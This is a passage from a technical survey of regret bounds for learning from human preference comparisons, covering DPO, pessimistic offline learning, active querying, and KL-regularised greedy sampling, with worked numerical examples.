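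The theorem also assumes a *linear MDP*, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. For more general models, Wu and Sun analyse a form of Thompson sampling whose guarantee requires a small eluder dimension for both the reward functions and the transition models. They measure past disagreement by summing absolute differences instead of squared ones. This dimension is never larger than the usual one, but it is still 999 in the example with one good response. The bound is on *Bayesian regret*, the average regret over problems drawn from a known prior, so regret on a particular problem may be higher.

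Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the linear reward but drop the assumption of linear transitions. They assume an oracle that finds a near-optimal policy for any given reward weights. Their learner draws random weights around the current estimate, asks the oracle for a policy, and compares a trajectory from it with one from the previous policy. Average regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. In the example with 10 features and κ = 150, that is about 390√T, or 390/√T per round, which falls below the maximum loss of 5 per round after about 6,000 comparisons.

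Much of this improvement comes from the oracle. The regret counts only the two policies in each comparison, not any experience the oracle needs to find them. For a chatbot, finding the best policy could take many conversations with real people or a reliable simulator of them. A second version of the algorithm reduces the interruptions by collecting trajectories in batches and using experimental design to select informative pairs. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested both versions on balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences generated from the task's true reward. The learned policies did about as well as policies trained directly on that reward.

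Known linear features suit conversations poorly because a linear MDP may need as many features as there are states. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) instead assume that rewards and transitions are smooth functions, so similar states and actions have similar consequences. Their learner receives one label per pair of trajectories and runs in polynomial time. They call their measure "weak" regret, but it is average regret because it counts the regret of both policies.

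The growth rate of regret depends on β_p = 1 + 2ν/n, where ν describes how smooth the function is and n is the number of inputs that describe a state and action. Regret is sublinear whenever β_p is above 1, and its main term grows like T to the power 1 − (β_p − 1)²/(2β_p(β_p + 1)). This approaches √T for extremely smooth functions. With ν = 2.5 and five inputs, the exponent is 11/12, so halving the average regret takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many comparisons. With ten inputs, it takes about a billion times as many. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible. For a chatbot, whose state is an entire transcript, the current bound guarantees little more than that the system eventually learns.

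### When "regret" describes the person

Some papers on learning from human feedback use regret to model how people choose. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people tend to prefer behaviour with less regret, meaning behaviour closer to the best possible decisions. They measure this regret over a single stretch of behaviour and use it to explain one person's choice, whereas the regret in the bounds is the learner's total loss over T rounds.

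For a single response, the two models of choice agree. The regret of response a is R*(x, a*) − R*(x, a), and under the regret-based model

P(a preferred to a′) = σ([R*(x, a*) − R*(x, a′)] − [R*(x, a*) − R*(x, a)]) = σ(R*(x, a) − R*(x, a′)).

The value of the best response cancels, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model.

The models can differ once a response has consequences. In the example of the broken program, the best possible total is 1.3. After the guess, the total can be at most 0.8, so the guess has a regret of 0.5, while the question has none.

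| What people compare | Prefer the question, reward model | Prefer the question, regret-based model |
|---|---|---|
| First replies, and the conversation ends there | 43% | 43% |
| First replies, and the conversation continues | 43% | 62% |
| Both complete conversations | 62% | 62% |

The regret-based model and the reward model can predict different preferences even for complete conversations, because outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the assistant asks for the error message in two conversations, but only one user can find it. The final answer is worth 1 in that conversation and 0 in the other. If asking was the right decision and both final answers were the best available, neither conversation has any regret, so the regret-based model predicts an even split. The reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the conversation with the better answer.

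A related idea appeared earlier in robotics and games. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the COACH method treats a person's feedback as the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the current policy would do on average.

If people do judge a first reply by its regret, there is less need to model the conversation as an MDP. A bandit learner would learn from comparisons of first replies that asking for the error message is better than guessing, because the raters would already have taken the second answer into account. But the raters would have to foresee how the conversation could go, and one who knows little about programming may not realise that an error message would help.

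## When does choosing the comparisons beat learning from a fixed set?

Bandit algorithms choose which responses people compare, but many developers can't, because they train on comparisons collected earlier. A value model can fit such a dataset very well and still produce a bad policy.

### One lucky win

Suppose the dataset for a prompt contains 1,000 comparisons of answer A with answer B and only one of A with answer C. The latent rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, so C beats A with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If C wins, the maximum likelihood fit scores C as far above A as the learner permits. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer then gives C and loses 1 in reward each time. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, however many comparisons of A with B are added.

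The usual guarantee for maximum likelihood allows this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error after n comparisons is of order κ√(d/n), but this error is a root mean square over the pairs in the dataset. If the learner limits reward differences to 3, its estimate for C against A is off by 4. Only one comparison in 1,001 involves that pair, so it contributes just √(16/1,001), or 0.13, to the root mean square error. But the policy picks the response with the highest score, which is the one the value model badly overrates.

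### Ranking by the lower bound

*Pessimism* fixes this by ranking each response by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, where optimism would use the highest. An optimistic learner can risk trying an uncertain response because people's choices will correct a mistaken estimate, but a learner with a fixed dataset gets no such correction.

Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so a lower bound needs a reference response, and Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common one in the data. With B as the reference, A's estimated lead of 0.5 after 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 0.065, so its 95% lower bound is about 0.39. C has only a single win over A, which it would still get 5% of the time if it were worth 2.9 less than A. Since A is about 0.5 above B, C's lower bound is about 2.4 below B. The pessimistic learner therefore chooses A.

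With many features, the learner computes each policy's lowest value over the whole confidence ellipsoid and picks the policy for which this lower bound is highest. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, no policy's lower bound exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at least as high as the best policy's lower bound. Its loss is then at most the gap between the best policy's true value and the best policy's lower bound, and this gap does not depend on uncertainty about bad responses.

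The resulting gap is of order

κ√(d/n) × Λ, where Λ = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

Here z is the average feature difference between the best responses and the reference, and Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the dataset. Λ measures *coverage*. If a share q of the comparisons test z directly and the rest are unrelated to it, Λ is 1/√q. With q = 1%, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons is only as informative as 1,000 relevant ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method must lose on the order of Λ√(d/n) on some problem, so no method can make up for poor coverage on every problem using the same data.

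Data can cover the best response without including it. In the example behind the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, four responses have features (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights are −1 and 0.1. The fourth response is the best, but it appears in no comparison. All but one of the comparisons are between the first two responses, which differ only in the second feature. The other is between the second and third responses, and the second wins it by luck with probability 27%. The greedy learner then estimates a positive weight for the first feature and picks one of the two worst responses, losing at least 1. Zhu and colleagues put its expected loss at 0.1 or more for every n above 1. The pessimistic learner discounts its uncertain estimate of the first weight but has a precise estimate of the second, so with enough data it picks the fourth response.

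Li and colleagues reduce the factor κ in this bound to at most √κ by weighting each comparison by its slope. Neither bound applies directly to a value model whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training has a similar effect for such models, because it keeps the policy's responses close to those in the data.

### Skipping the value model

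*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate value model. Rearranging the formula for the KL-optimal policy π gives the reward as

R(x, a) = (1/η) log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison, so DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts π directly to maximize the probability of the observed choices.

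Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods on a fixed dataset. Their rewards are linear in d_R features, and their policies have log-probabilities that are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. Both methods lose up to (1/η) times the KL divergence of the best policy from π₀, because both aim at the penalised objective. They differ in the error from limited data:

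| Method | Error from limited data | Error for d_R = d_P = 100, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, then policy | √(d_R/n) | 0.1 for every η |
| DPO | ηd_P/n | 0.01 for η = 1, 0.1 for η = 10, 1 for η = 100 |

DPO looks better at η = 1, but a small η makes the loss from the penalty large. If the KL divergence is 2, that loss is 2 for η = 1 and 0.2 for η = 10. A developer with a value model can make this loss negligible by choosing a very large η. With DPO, the best compromise is an η of about √(n/d_P), which brings the error back to order √(d_P/n). The remaining difference is that the value model's error depends on d_R instead of d_P, so a value model needs less data when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy.

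Nika and colleagues find that DPO has the advantage when the true reward isn't linear. The value model then has a constant error that more data can't remove, while DPO's extra error is (1/η) KL(π_best ‖ π*_η), where π_best is the best policy it can represent. This term is exactly how far π_best falls short of the optimum of the penalised objective J, so it vanishes only if DPO can represent nearly optimal policies. A larger η alone doesn't guarantee this, although Nika and colleagues argue that it makes the term vanish.

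Neither method is pessimistic, and both bounds contain coverage factors. If C wins its only comparison, DPO can always improve its fit by making C more probable, so it ends up outputting C almost every time.

### A rare prompt that random sampling misses

A developer who can still collect labels can fill such gaps in the data. Developers usually pick prompts at random, but Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a problem where this fails.

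Suppose there are a million prompts, each with two responses, and the developer can pay for 10,000 labels. The first response's features minus the second's are (1, 0) for every prompt except one rare prompt, where they are (−½, √3/2). The true weights are (13.8, 23.9), so the first response is better by 13.8 on every prompt.

Random sampling misses the rare prompt with probability 99%. There is also a 99% chance that all 10,000 choices favour the better response. When both happen, the maximum likelihood fit puts the maximum allowed weight on the first feature and none on the second, which gives (27.6, 0). On the rare prompt, this value model scores the better response 13.8 below the worse one, so the policy picks the worse response and loses 13.8.

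Das and colleagues call this a constant gap because they measure the loss on the worst prompt. The average loss over all prompts is 0.000014. The theorem also assumes far fewer labels than prompts. With a fixed set of prompts, random sampling would find the rare one after a few million draws, although Li and colleagues describe the result as showing that the gap may not shrink as samples increase. The example therefore matters mainly to a developer who can't accept a bad answer to a rare question, such as one about a drug overdose.

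The remedy of Das and colleagues is to choose the prompt as well as the pair:

1. Fit the weights to all the labels so far.
2. Among all prompts and all pairs of responses, find the pair with the largest uncertainty w, and ask about it.
3. When the budget runs out, average the fitted weights from all rounds and give the response that scores highest under this average.

In the example, this learner asks about the rare prompt within its first two labels. If people choose the better response both times, as they almost certainly will, fitting those two labels recovers the true weights exactly.

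The proof resembles the one for Maximum-Informative-Pair. Because the learner also chooses the prompt, no pair on any prompt was more uncertain than the one the learner asked about, so the bound covers every prompt at once. The gap on each prompt is of order d√(κ/T), which is the d√(κT) regret bound of Li and colleagues divided by T. Unlike Maximum-Informative-Pair, this learner never drops poor responses, because only paid labellers see the pairs.

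This bound is too weak to explain the success in the example. Weights of length 27.6 allow reward differences of up to 27.6, so κ is about 10¹². The bound is then about 2√(10¹²/10⁴) = 20,000, while the loss can't exceed 13.8.

The rate for active choice is also no better than a good fixed dataset would give. If the comparisons cover all d directions evenly, Λ is about √d, and the pessimistic bound of Li and colleagues also becomes d√(κ/n). The theory therefore supports active choice when random data would cover some directions poorly, but gives little reason to expect a gain otherwise. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises the same doubt about modern language models, whose own responses may already provide a rich set of candidates.

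### Uncertain rewards and uncertain winners

Choosing by uncertainty alone can also waste labels. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 2 ± 1 for one pair of responses and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. Das and colleagues' rule selects the first pair, although its winner is already clear. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) subtract the size of the estimated difference from the error bound. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so their learner selects the second.

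An example with d pairs, each depending on a separate feature, shows the difference between choosing by uncertainty and using Zhao and Jun's rule. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small ε. Choosing by uncertainty spreads the labels evenly, so it takes about d/ε² labels to identify every winner. Zhao and Jun's rule soon stops sampling the easy pairs and takes about d + 1/ε² labels. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

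About half of those 200 labels go to the pair where a mistake would add only 0.1 to the regret. This is reasonable if the aim is a value model that orders all responses correctly, which is what Zhao and Jun want. They object that the gap used by Das and colleagues is zero as soon as the model identifies the best response, even if it puts the second and third in the wrong order. If the aim is low regret, however, close pairs are the least urgent to get right.

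Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm has a label bound that adapts to the difficulty of each problem. The bound's leading term is within a factor of about κ/8 of a lower bound, up to logarithms. But the algorithm starts with a warm-up that doesn't adapt to difficulty, and for the 100 pairs above, the warm-up formula gives more than 200 million labels.

### Asking only when in doubt

An assistant in use can't choose its prompts, but it can choose when to ask for feedback, so the number of labels can differ from the number of rounds. For example, it may serve a million people and ask only a few thousand of them to compare answers.

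The learner in Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues' *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) keeps every preference function that fits the labels so far. For each new prompt, it lists the responses that at least one of these functions ranks first. If there is only one, the learner shows that response twice and doesn't ask for a comparison. Otherwise it draws two from the list and asks which is better. It draws uniformly until the possible regret reaches about √T, then draws the weaker responses less often, as in Saha and Krishnamurthy's method.

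Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the best response to any prompt beats another response. The regret, which adds the losses of both responses, is of order

min{√T, dim/Δ},

where dim is the eluder dimension, and the number of labels is of order min{T, dim²/Δ²}. Both leave out factors for the number of responses and the width of the confidence set.

To see where dim/Δ comes from, suppose the learner is still unsure which response is best. Then some function that fits the data scores another response at least as high as the best one, while the true function scores it at least Δ lower, so the two functions differ by at least Δ. In a class with eluder dimension dim, the n-th largest difference is of order √(dim/n), which falls below Δ after about dim/Δ² rounds. The differences up to that point add up to about 2dim/Δ, and the learner makes no more mistakes afterwards. With dim = 50 and Δ =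 0.5, the total is about 200, however many rounds the assistant runs.

The omitted factors are large, partly because the learner draws its pair at random and may miss the one it is unsure about. The label bound includes the cube of the number of responses and the cube of a confidence term. For the Bradley–Terry model with reward differences of at most 1, the confidence term exceeds 3,700 before cubing, at 95% confidence. Even with two responses, dim = 1 and Δ = 1, the bound is above 4 × 10¹¹ labels. In any run with fewer rounds than that, the bound allows the learner to request a label every round.

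Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, obtain smaller bounds for linear rewards. Their learner picks one response at random and finds the response with the highest optimistic estimate against it. If the uncertainty w of this pair is below a threshold of order Δ/√d, the learner shows the pair without asking for a comparison. Otherwise it draws the first response from its current policy, asks for a comparison, and updates.

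By the determinant argument, the squared uncertainties of the labelled pairs add up to order d. Each is at least Δ²/d, so at most about d²/Δ² pairs are labelled. Regret after n labels is of order d√n, so substituting this count for n gives regret of order d²/Δ. Neither bound grows with T or polynomially with the number of responses.

These improvements depend on knowing Δ in advance to set the learner's threshold, which the method of Sekhari and colleagues doesn't require. The regret also leaves out the random response, on the assumption that users take the better of the two. Suppose the learner always shows A with a random choice from A, B and C. If users choose by the Bradley–Terry model and rely on the answer they pick, they lose about 0.15 per round indefinitely. An assistant could avoid most of this loss by showing only the first response whenever it doesn't need a label.

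### When the margin is close to zero

Changing one word in the best answer often gives another that is almost as good, so Δ may be tiny. Sekhari and colleagues assume that each prompt has a single best response, which rules out exact ties. Ji, He and Gu define Δ over only the responses that are strictly worse than the best, so exact ties don't shrink it, but near-ties still do.

The table gives their bounds for d = 50, without κ, constants and logarithms:

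| Smallest margin Δ | Labels, d²/Δ² | Regret, d²/Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.005 | 100,000,000 | 500,000 |

Over a million rounds, a learner that requests a comparison in every round has a regret bound of d√T = 50,000. Selective querying therefore has no guaranteed advantage once Δ falls to 0.05. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some such limit is unavoidable. With K responses, any learner whose regret is always of order √(KT) must request comparisons in a constant fraction of the rounds on some problem with Δ = √(K/T).

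Sekhari and colleagues also have a bound that counts close prompts separately, so a few of them needn't ruin the guarantee. But their bound on the number of labels includes the square of the number of rounds with a margin below some chosen ε. If a thousand rounds in a million are that close, they add at least on the order of a million labels to the bound, which is no better than asking for a label every round.

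A developer can instead treat the threshold as a tolerance. If Ji, He and Gu's learner sets the threshold as though Δ were 0.1, it uses at most about 250,000 labels. When it doesn't ask for a label, its chosen response is within about 0.1 of the best, by the same argument as before. Over a million rounds, this saves three quarters of the labels but makes the regret bound two and a half times as large, at about 125,000.

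## Why does staying close to a reference model make regret grow so slowly?

When some responses are almost as good as the best one, no algorithm can keep plain or average regret below order √T. KL-regularised regret, which penalises moving away from the reference policy π₀, can grow like log T instead. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The slower growth comes from the shape of the penalised objective near its maximum.

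### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E[R*(x, a)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π₀), with a drawn from π.

Since R* equals (1/η) log e^(ηR*), the reward and the penalty fit into one logarithm:

J(π) = (1/η) E[ log( π₀(a | x)e^(ηR*(x, a)) / π(a | x) ) ].

The numerator adds up to Z = Σ π₀(a | x)e^(ηR*(x, a)) over all responses, so dividing it by Z gives a policy:

π*_η(a | x) = π₀(a | x)e^(ηR*(x, a)) / Z.

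The objective then becomes

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π*_η).

A KL divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so π*_η is the unique maximizer. It is an *exponential tilt* of the reference policy, meaning that each additional 1/η of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by e.

The same formula gives the regret of any other policy:

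J(π*_η) − J(π) = (1/η) KL(π ‖ π*_η).

In the earlier example, the answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and equal probabilities under π₀, and η = 2. The policy that always gives A has a divergence of log(1/0.665), or about 0.408, from the optimal policy. Dividing this by η gives the regret of 0.204 found earlier.

### Why errors count by their square

A learner doesn't know R*, so it tilts π₀ by its estimate. Suppose it knows the rewards of A and C exactly but misjudges B:

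| Error in B's reward | Probability of B | KL-regularised regret | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.210 | 0.0017 | +0.013 |
| 0 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 0.284 | 0.0020 | −0.015 |
| +0.2 | 0.326 | 0.0083 | −0.031 |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the regret. At the optimum, moving a little probability from A to B loses as much reward as it saves in penalty, to first order, so the remaining regret is proportional to the square of the error.

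Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved this in general in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The regret of the tilted policy is at most η times the value model's squared error, averaged over responses from a tilt between the estimated and the optimal one. Their formula contains the variance of the error rather than the average squared error, so overrating every response to a prompt by the same amount adds no regret. This suits learning from comparisons, because comparisons can't reveal such an error.

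Without the penalty, the learner can lose about as much reward per round as the error in its estimate. If B is 0.1 worse than A and the learner overrates B by slightly more than 0.1, it always chooses B and loses 0.1 per round.

Errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t rounds. If they are exactly 1/√t, they add up to about 198.5 over 10,000 rounds and 1,998.5 over a million, while their squares, 1/t, add up to about 9.8 and 14.4. The sum of the errors grows like √T and the sum of their squares grows like log T, so squaring the errors accounts for the whole change in regret from √T to log T.

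Only the KL-regularised regret grows logarithmically. As the last column of the table shows, average reward still changes in proportion to the error itself. Errors in one run tend to keep the same sign for a long time, so the total reward that people gain or lose relative to π*_η can still be of order √T. KL-regularised regret stays small because a change in the KL penalty offsets nearly all of this change in reward.

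### Fewer samples for the same precision

The usual number of samples for a policy within ε of the best is of order 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues brought this down to 1/ε for the penalised objective, using an algorithm with two stages:

1. Draw pairs of responses from π₀, ask people to compare them, fit a value model and tilt π₀ by it.
2. Draw new pairs from this intermediate policy, refit the value model to all the comparisons, and tilt π₀ again.

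The first stage needs on the order of η²D² comparisons, where D² measures coverage and is the largest possible ratio between the squared error on one response and the average squared error on responses from π₀. That many comparisons are enough to bring every error below about 1/η, which makes the intermediate policy similar to the final one. The second stage needs on the order of η/ε comparisons. Both counts also contain the logarithm of the size of the reward class and a factor e^B for rewards between 0 and B.

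With η = 2 and D² = 100, and ignoring those other factors, the first stage needs 400 comparisons whatever the target ε. The second needs 200 for ε = 0.01 and 2,000 for ε = 0.001, compared with 10,000 and 1,000,000 at the usual rate. Poor coverage therefore adds a fixed number of comparisons instead of multiplying the number needed to reach a given precision. In a simulation with five responses per prompt, the two-stage method came much closer to the optimum than drawing the same number of comparisons only from π₀.

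Zhao and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They used a problem with M prompts and two responses to each, one better than the other by c. After T ratings, each prompt has about T/M of them, so the learner can't reliably tell which response is better if c is about √(M/T). If it splits its probability evenly between the two, it falls short of the optimum by about ηc²/8, or ηM/(8T). Getting within ε of the optimum therefore takes on the order of ηM/ε ratings.

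This calculation assumes that ηc is small. If ηc is large, the optimal policy almost always gives the better response, choosing evenly between the two loses about c/2, and the number of samples needed returns to order 1/ε². The fast rate therefore applies only once ε is below about 1/η. With η = 50, ε must be below about 0.02 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

### Logarithmic regret with optimism

The two-stage method needs a reference policy with good coverage, and it controls only the final policy. A few months later, largely the same team removed the coverage condition and bounded the regret over all rounds. The algorithm in Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward and tilts π₀ by the sum. Its regret is of order

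η d_E log(NT),

for a class of N reward functions with eluder dimension d_E. The definition of d_E here adds up squared uncertainties over the rounds, so for linear rewards d_E itself grows like log T, and the total is a power of log T.

The squared-error bound averages over a policy between the learner's and the optimal one, but the learner collects data only from its own policy. The proof uses optimism to handle this mismatch. If the estimate plus bonus is never below the true reward, the average under the learner's own policy is at least as large, so the bound still holds with that average instead. The errors that matter are then those on responses the learner shows people, and these errors shrink as it collects feedback.

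Earlier analyses of the same objective proved only √T regret bounds, mainly because they bounded the value model's errors under the optimal and learned policies separately, although these errors almost cancel when the policies are close. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the looser bounds to a term that those proofs discarded, the difference in estimated objective between the two policies. But that term equals −(1/η) KL(π*_η ‖ π) and is itself second-order.

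The theorem covers numerical rewards. An extension to conversations of H turns multiplies the bound by H² and requires further assumptions about the value functions. Zhao and colleagues only remark that the result should also hold for comparisons. The bound for comparisons came in 2026, along with a closer analysis of whether the bonus is needed.

### Greedy sampling explores by itself

An uncertainty bonus for a large value model takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues leave it out. Their learner fits a value model to all the comparisons so far and draws a response from π₀ tilted by that model. This is called *greedy sampling*, although the draws are random.

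Staying close to the reference model slows the growth of regret because the tilt can lower a response's probability only by a bounded factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then e^(ηR) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does Z. Every candidate for the optimal policy therefore gives each response a probability within a factor e^η of its probability under π₀.

This would have corrected the learner that tried a short and a long answer once each, got unlucky, and never showed the long one again. With equal reference probabilities and η = 2, a tilted policy would still show the long answer at least 1/(1 + e²) of the time, or about 12%, so the learner would soon discover its mistake.

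Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order e^η d_E log(NT), omitting some other factors of η. They also show that greedy fitting needs only order 1/ε comparisons from a fixed dataset if the dataset covers the responses of π₀. The lucky win that misled a greedy learner in such a dataset does less harm here, because the tilt limits how much probability the lucky response can gain.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, then removed the eluder dimension. Any two tilted policies are within a factor e^(2η) of each other, since each weight and each normalising constant can differ by at most e^η. Data from any past round are therefore evidence about every policy the learner might use now. After t rounds, the average squared error under the current policy is at most of order e^(2η) log(NT)/t, however complicated the reward class is. Adding this up over t gives regret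 of order

ηe^(2η) log T log(NT).

Wang and colleagues prove this for ratings and for Bradley–Terry comparisons. They also work out optimistic algorithms for comparisons, whose regret is of order η d_E or √(d_E T), whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. The table leaves out the shared factor η log(NT) and takes d_E = 1,000 and T = 10,000. For the proof of Wu and colleagues it uses the factor ηe^(2η) that Wang and colleagues found when they traced the constants:

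| Guarantee | Remaining factor | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | d_E | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | e^(2η) d_E | 7,400 | 55,000 | 400,000 |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | e^(2η) log T | 68 | 500 | 3,700 |

The eluder dimension can disappear from the regret bound because the optimal policy rarely uses the responses that are hard to find. If one response in 1,000 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, a learner has to try hundreds of them before it finds the good one. But if all 1,000 are equally likely under π₀ and η = 2, π*_η gives the good one only 0.7% of the time, so a learner that hasn't found it has little regret.

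For π*_η to give the good response half the time, e^η must be 999, which makes e^(2η) about a million. In general, if π₀ gives the only good response with a small probability p, raising that probability to one half requires e^(2η) to be about 1/p². The difficulty of searching therefore returns through the penalty weight when the target policy depends on finding a rare response.

### Penalties other than KL

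Researchers have tried other penalties because a KL penalty doesn't always stop a policy from exploiting errors in the value model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithmic bound to a family of f-divergence penalties. An *f-divergence* is the average of f(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) over responses from π₀, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty.

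The theorem requires the derivative of f to be invertible and undefined at zero. This ensures that the optimal policy assigns positive probability to every response that π₀ can give. The KL divergence in either direction, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and a mixture of KL and chi-squared all meet this condition. Chi-squared alone and total variation do not, and under them the optimal policy may assign zero probability to some of those responses.

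With an optimistic learner, regret is of order ηC d_E log(NT), where C depends on the penalty. C is 1 for the usual KL penalty and below 1 for the chi-squared mixture. For KL in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), C is the largest factor by which a candidate policy raises any response's probability, which can be very large. For example, if the only good response has probability 0.001 under π₀ and η = 2, the optimal policy under this penalty produces that response about half the time, so C is about 500.

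Wu, Shi and colleagues conclude that the chi-squared mixture has tighter bounds than KL, and its gaps were also smaller in their simulations with ten responses. But the gaps are measured against different objectives. Adding a chi-squared term strengthens the penalty, which moves the optimum closer to π₀ and leaves less regret to incur. Neither the theorem nor the simulations show that people would get better answers.

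The same paper has a second algorithm, which avoids the bonus by sampling responses whose probability is most sensitive to errors in the value model. It performed best in the simulations, though greedy sampling was competitive. The second algorithm guarantees a gap of order 1/T for the final policy, but only in the limit of many rounds.

### When regret stops growing

Kang gets regret that grows more slowly than log T by measuring temperature-zero regret, the loss from giving the response with the highest estimated reward. Small errors in the estimates then add no regret, as long as the best response still has the highest estimate.

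Suppose the best response to every prompt leads by at least some fixed margin. A value model that ranks another response first must then predict people's choices measurably worse than the true model does. Both responses in each comparison come from the current tilted policy, which keeps every response's probability above some minimum, so every round supplies at least a minimum amount of evidence against the wrong model. The probability that a wrong model still fits best after t rounds therefore falls like e^(−ct) for some constant c, and the sum of these probabilities stays finite however long the learner runs.

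The constant c can be tiny. If rewards average zero under π₀ and lie between −1 and 1, c contains a factor e^(−8η). Suppose also that a wrong model's average log-likelihood on comparisons from π₀ is 0.01 lower than the correct model's. Then for η = 1, 1/c is about 3 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is uninformative for tens of billions of rounds.

The margin condition is also much stronger than it looks, because it must hold for every reward function the learner might fit. Suppose two of these functions rank different responses first, and the learner can move gradually from one function to the other by adjusting weights. Somewhere along the way, two responses must tie for first, which breaks the condition. A linear or neural value model with continuously adjustable weights can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its settings already agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. So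 the theorem is about choosing among separate groups of reward functions with gaps between them. A margin for the true reward alone may be enough for linear models, since large errors become exponentially rare, but Kang doesn't prove this.

Kang acknowledges that his simulation violates the condition, since its function class includes a function that gives every response the same value. The simulation used six responses and the 47th randomly generated problem, the first with a large enough margin. In that problem, the best response led by at least 0.27 for every prompt. For η = 1, 2 and 3, temperature-zero regret per round was close to zero well before round 100.

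This kind of bounded regret is little evidence for greedy sampling in particular. Kang also proves that with comparisons drawn only from π₀, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, without the factor e^(−8η). A learner that always showed people random responses from the reference model would therefore also have bounded temperature-zero regret, with a better constant.

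### Counting both responses

The greedy results for comparisons also leave out part of the regret. Like Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues don't count the second response in each pair, which comes from π₀ and never improves. If we count it in the example with A, B and C, even the KL-regularised regret, averaged over both responses, is at least 0.077 per round, or about 770 over 10,000 rounds. The total regret then grows in proportion to T unless π₀ is already optimal.

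The second response also helps the learner by continuing to test answers that the current policy has almost stopped giving. "Greedy" sampling therefore includes some exploration that isn't counted as such.

Regret can stay logarithmic even when both responses are counted, if the learner draws the pair differently. In the optimistic algorithm of Wu, Shi and colleagues, the second response comes from the previous round's policy. Its regret was already counted one round earlier, so counting both responses changes the total very little. Drawing both responses from the current greedy policy also works in principle. Comparing them gives information about differences in reward, and the variance of the error, which determines the regret, depends only on such differences. But this learner relies on the tilt alone to explore, so the strength of the penalty is decisive.

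### How strong does the penalty have to be?

The default penalty weight was 0.02 for InstructGPT, which corresponds to η = 50, and 0.1 in the original DPO paper, which corresponds to η = 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, e^(2η) is about 5 × 10⁸ when η is 10 and about 3 × 10⁴³ when η is 50.

The tilt depends on η multiplied by the reward, and the rewards from real value models aren't limited to a range of 1. If the largest reward difference is 5, about what Li and colleagues' measurement of κ implied, η = 50 is equivalent to η = 250 on the unit scale, and the factor is about 10²¹⁷. Comparing penalty weights between systems therefore means little without comparing their reward scales.

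Even a strong penalty doesn't make the greedy bound small. With rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that ignores all feedback and keeps using π₀ has KL-regularised regret of at most η/8 per round. With the constants from Wang and colleagues' proof for ratings, 1,000 candidate reward functions and 95% confidence, the greedy bound is tighter than this one only after about 4 million rounds for η = 1 and about 26 billion for η = 5.

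Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Some such factor is necessary for a learner that sees only ratings of its own responses, as the example of the short and long answers shows when η = 50. After the unlucky start, which happens to 12% of learners, the short answer's average settles near 0.6 while the long one's stays at 0. The tilted policy then shows the long answer only about once in e³⁰, or 10¹³, rounds, and the learner loses about 0.2 per round until it does. In this case greedy sampling is hardly better than always showing the leader.

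The simulations are consistent with this. At η = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy learners had slightly higher regret than optimistic ones. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 on a small problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism for small and moderate η, but higher regret for large η. This supports the predicted direction of the change, but the problem is too small to show at what η a language model would need a bonus.

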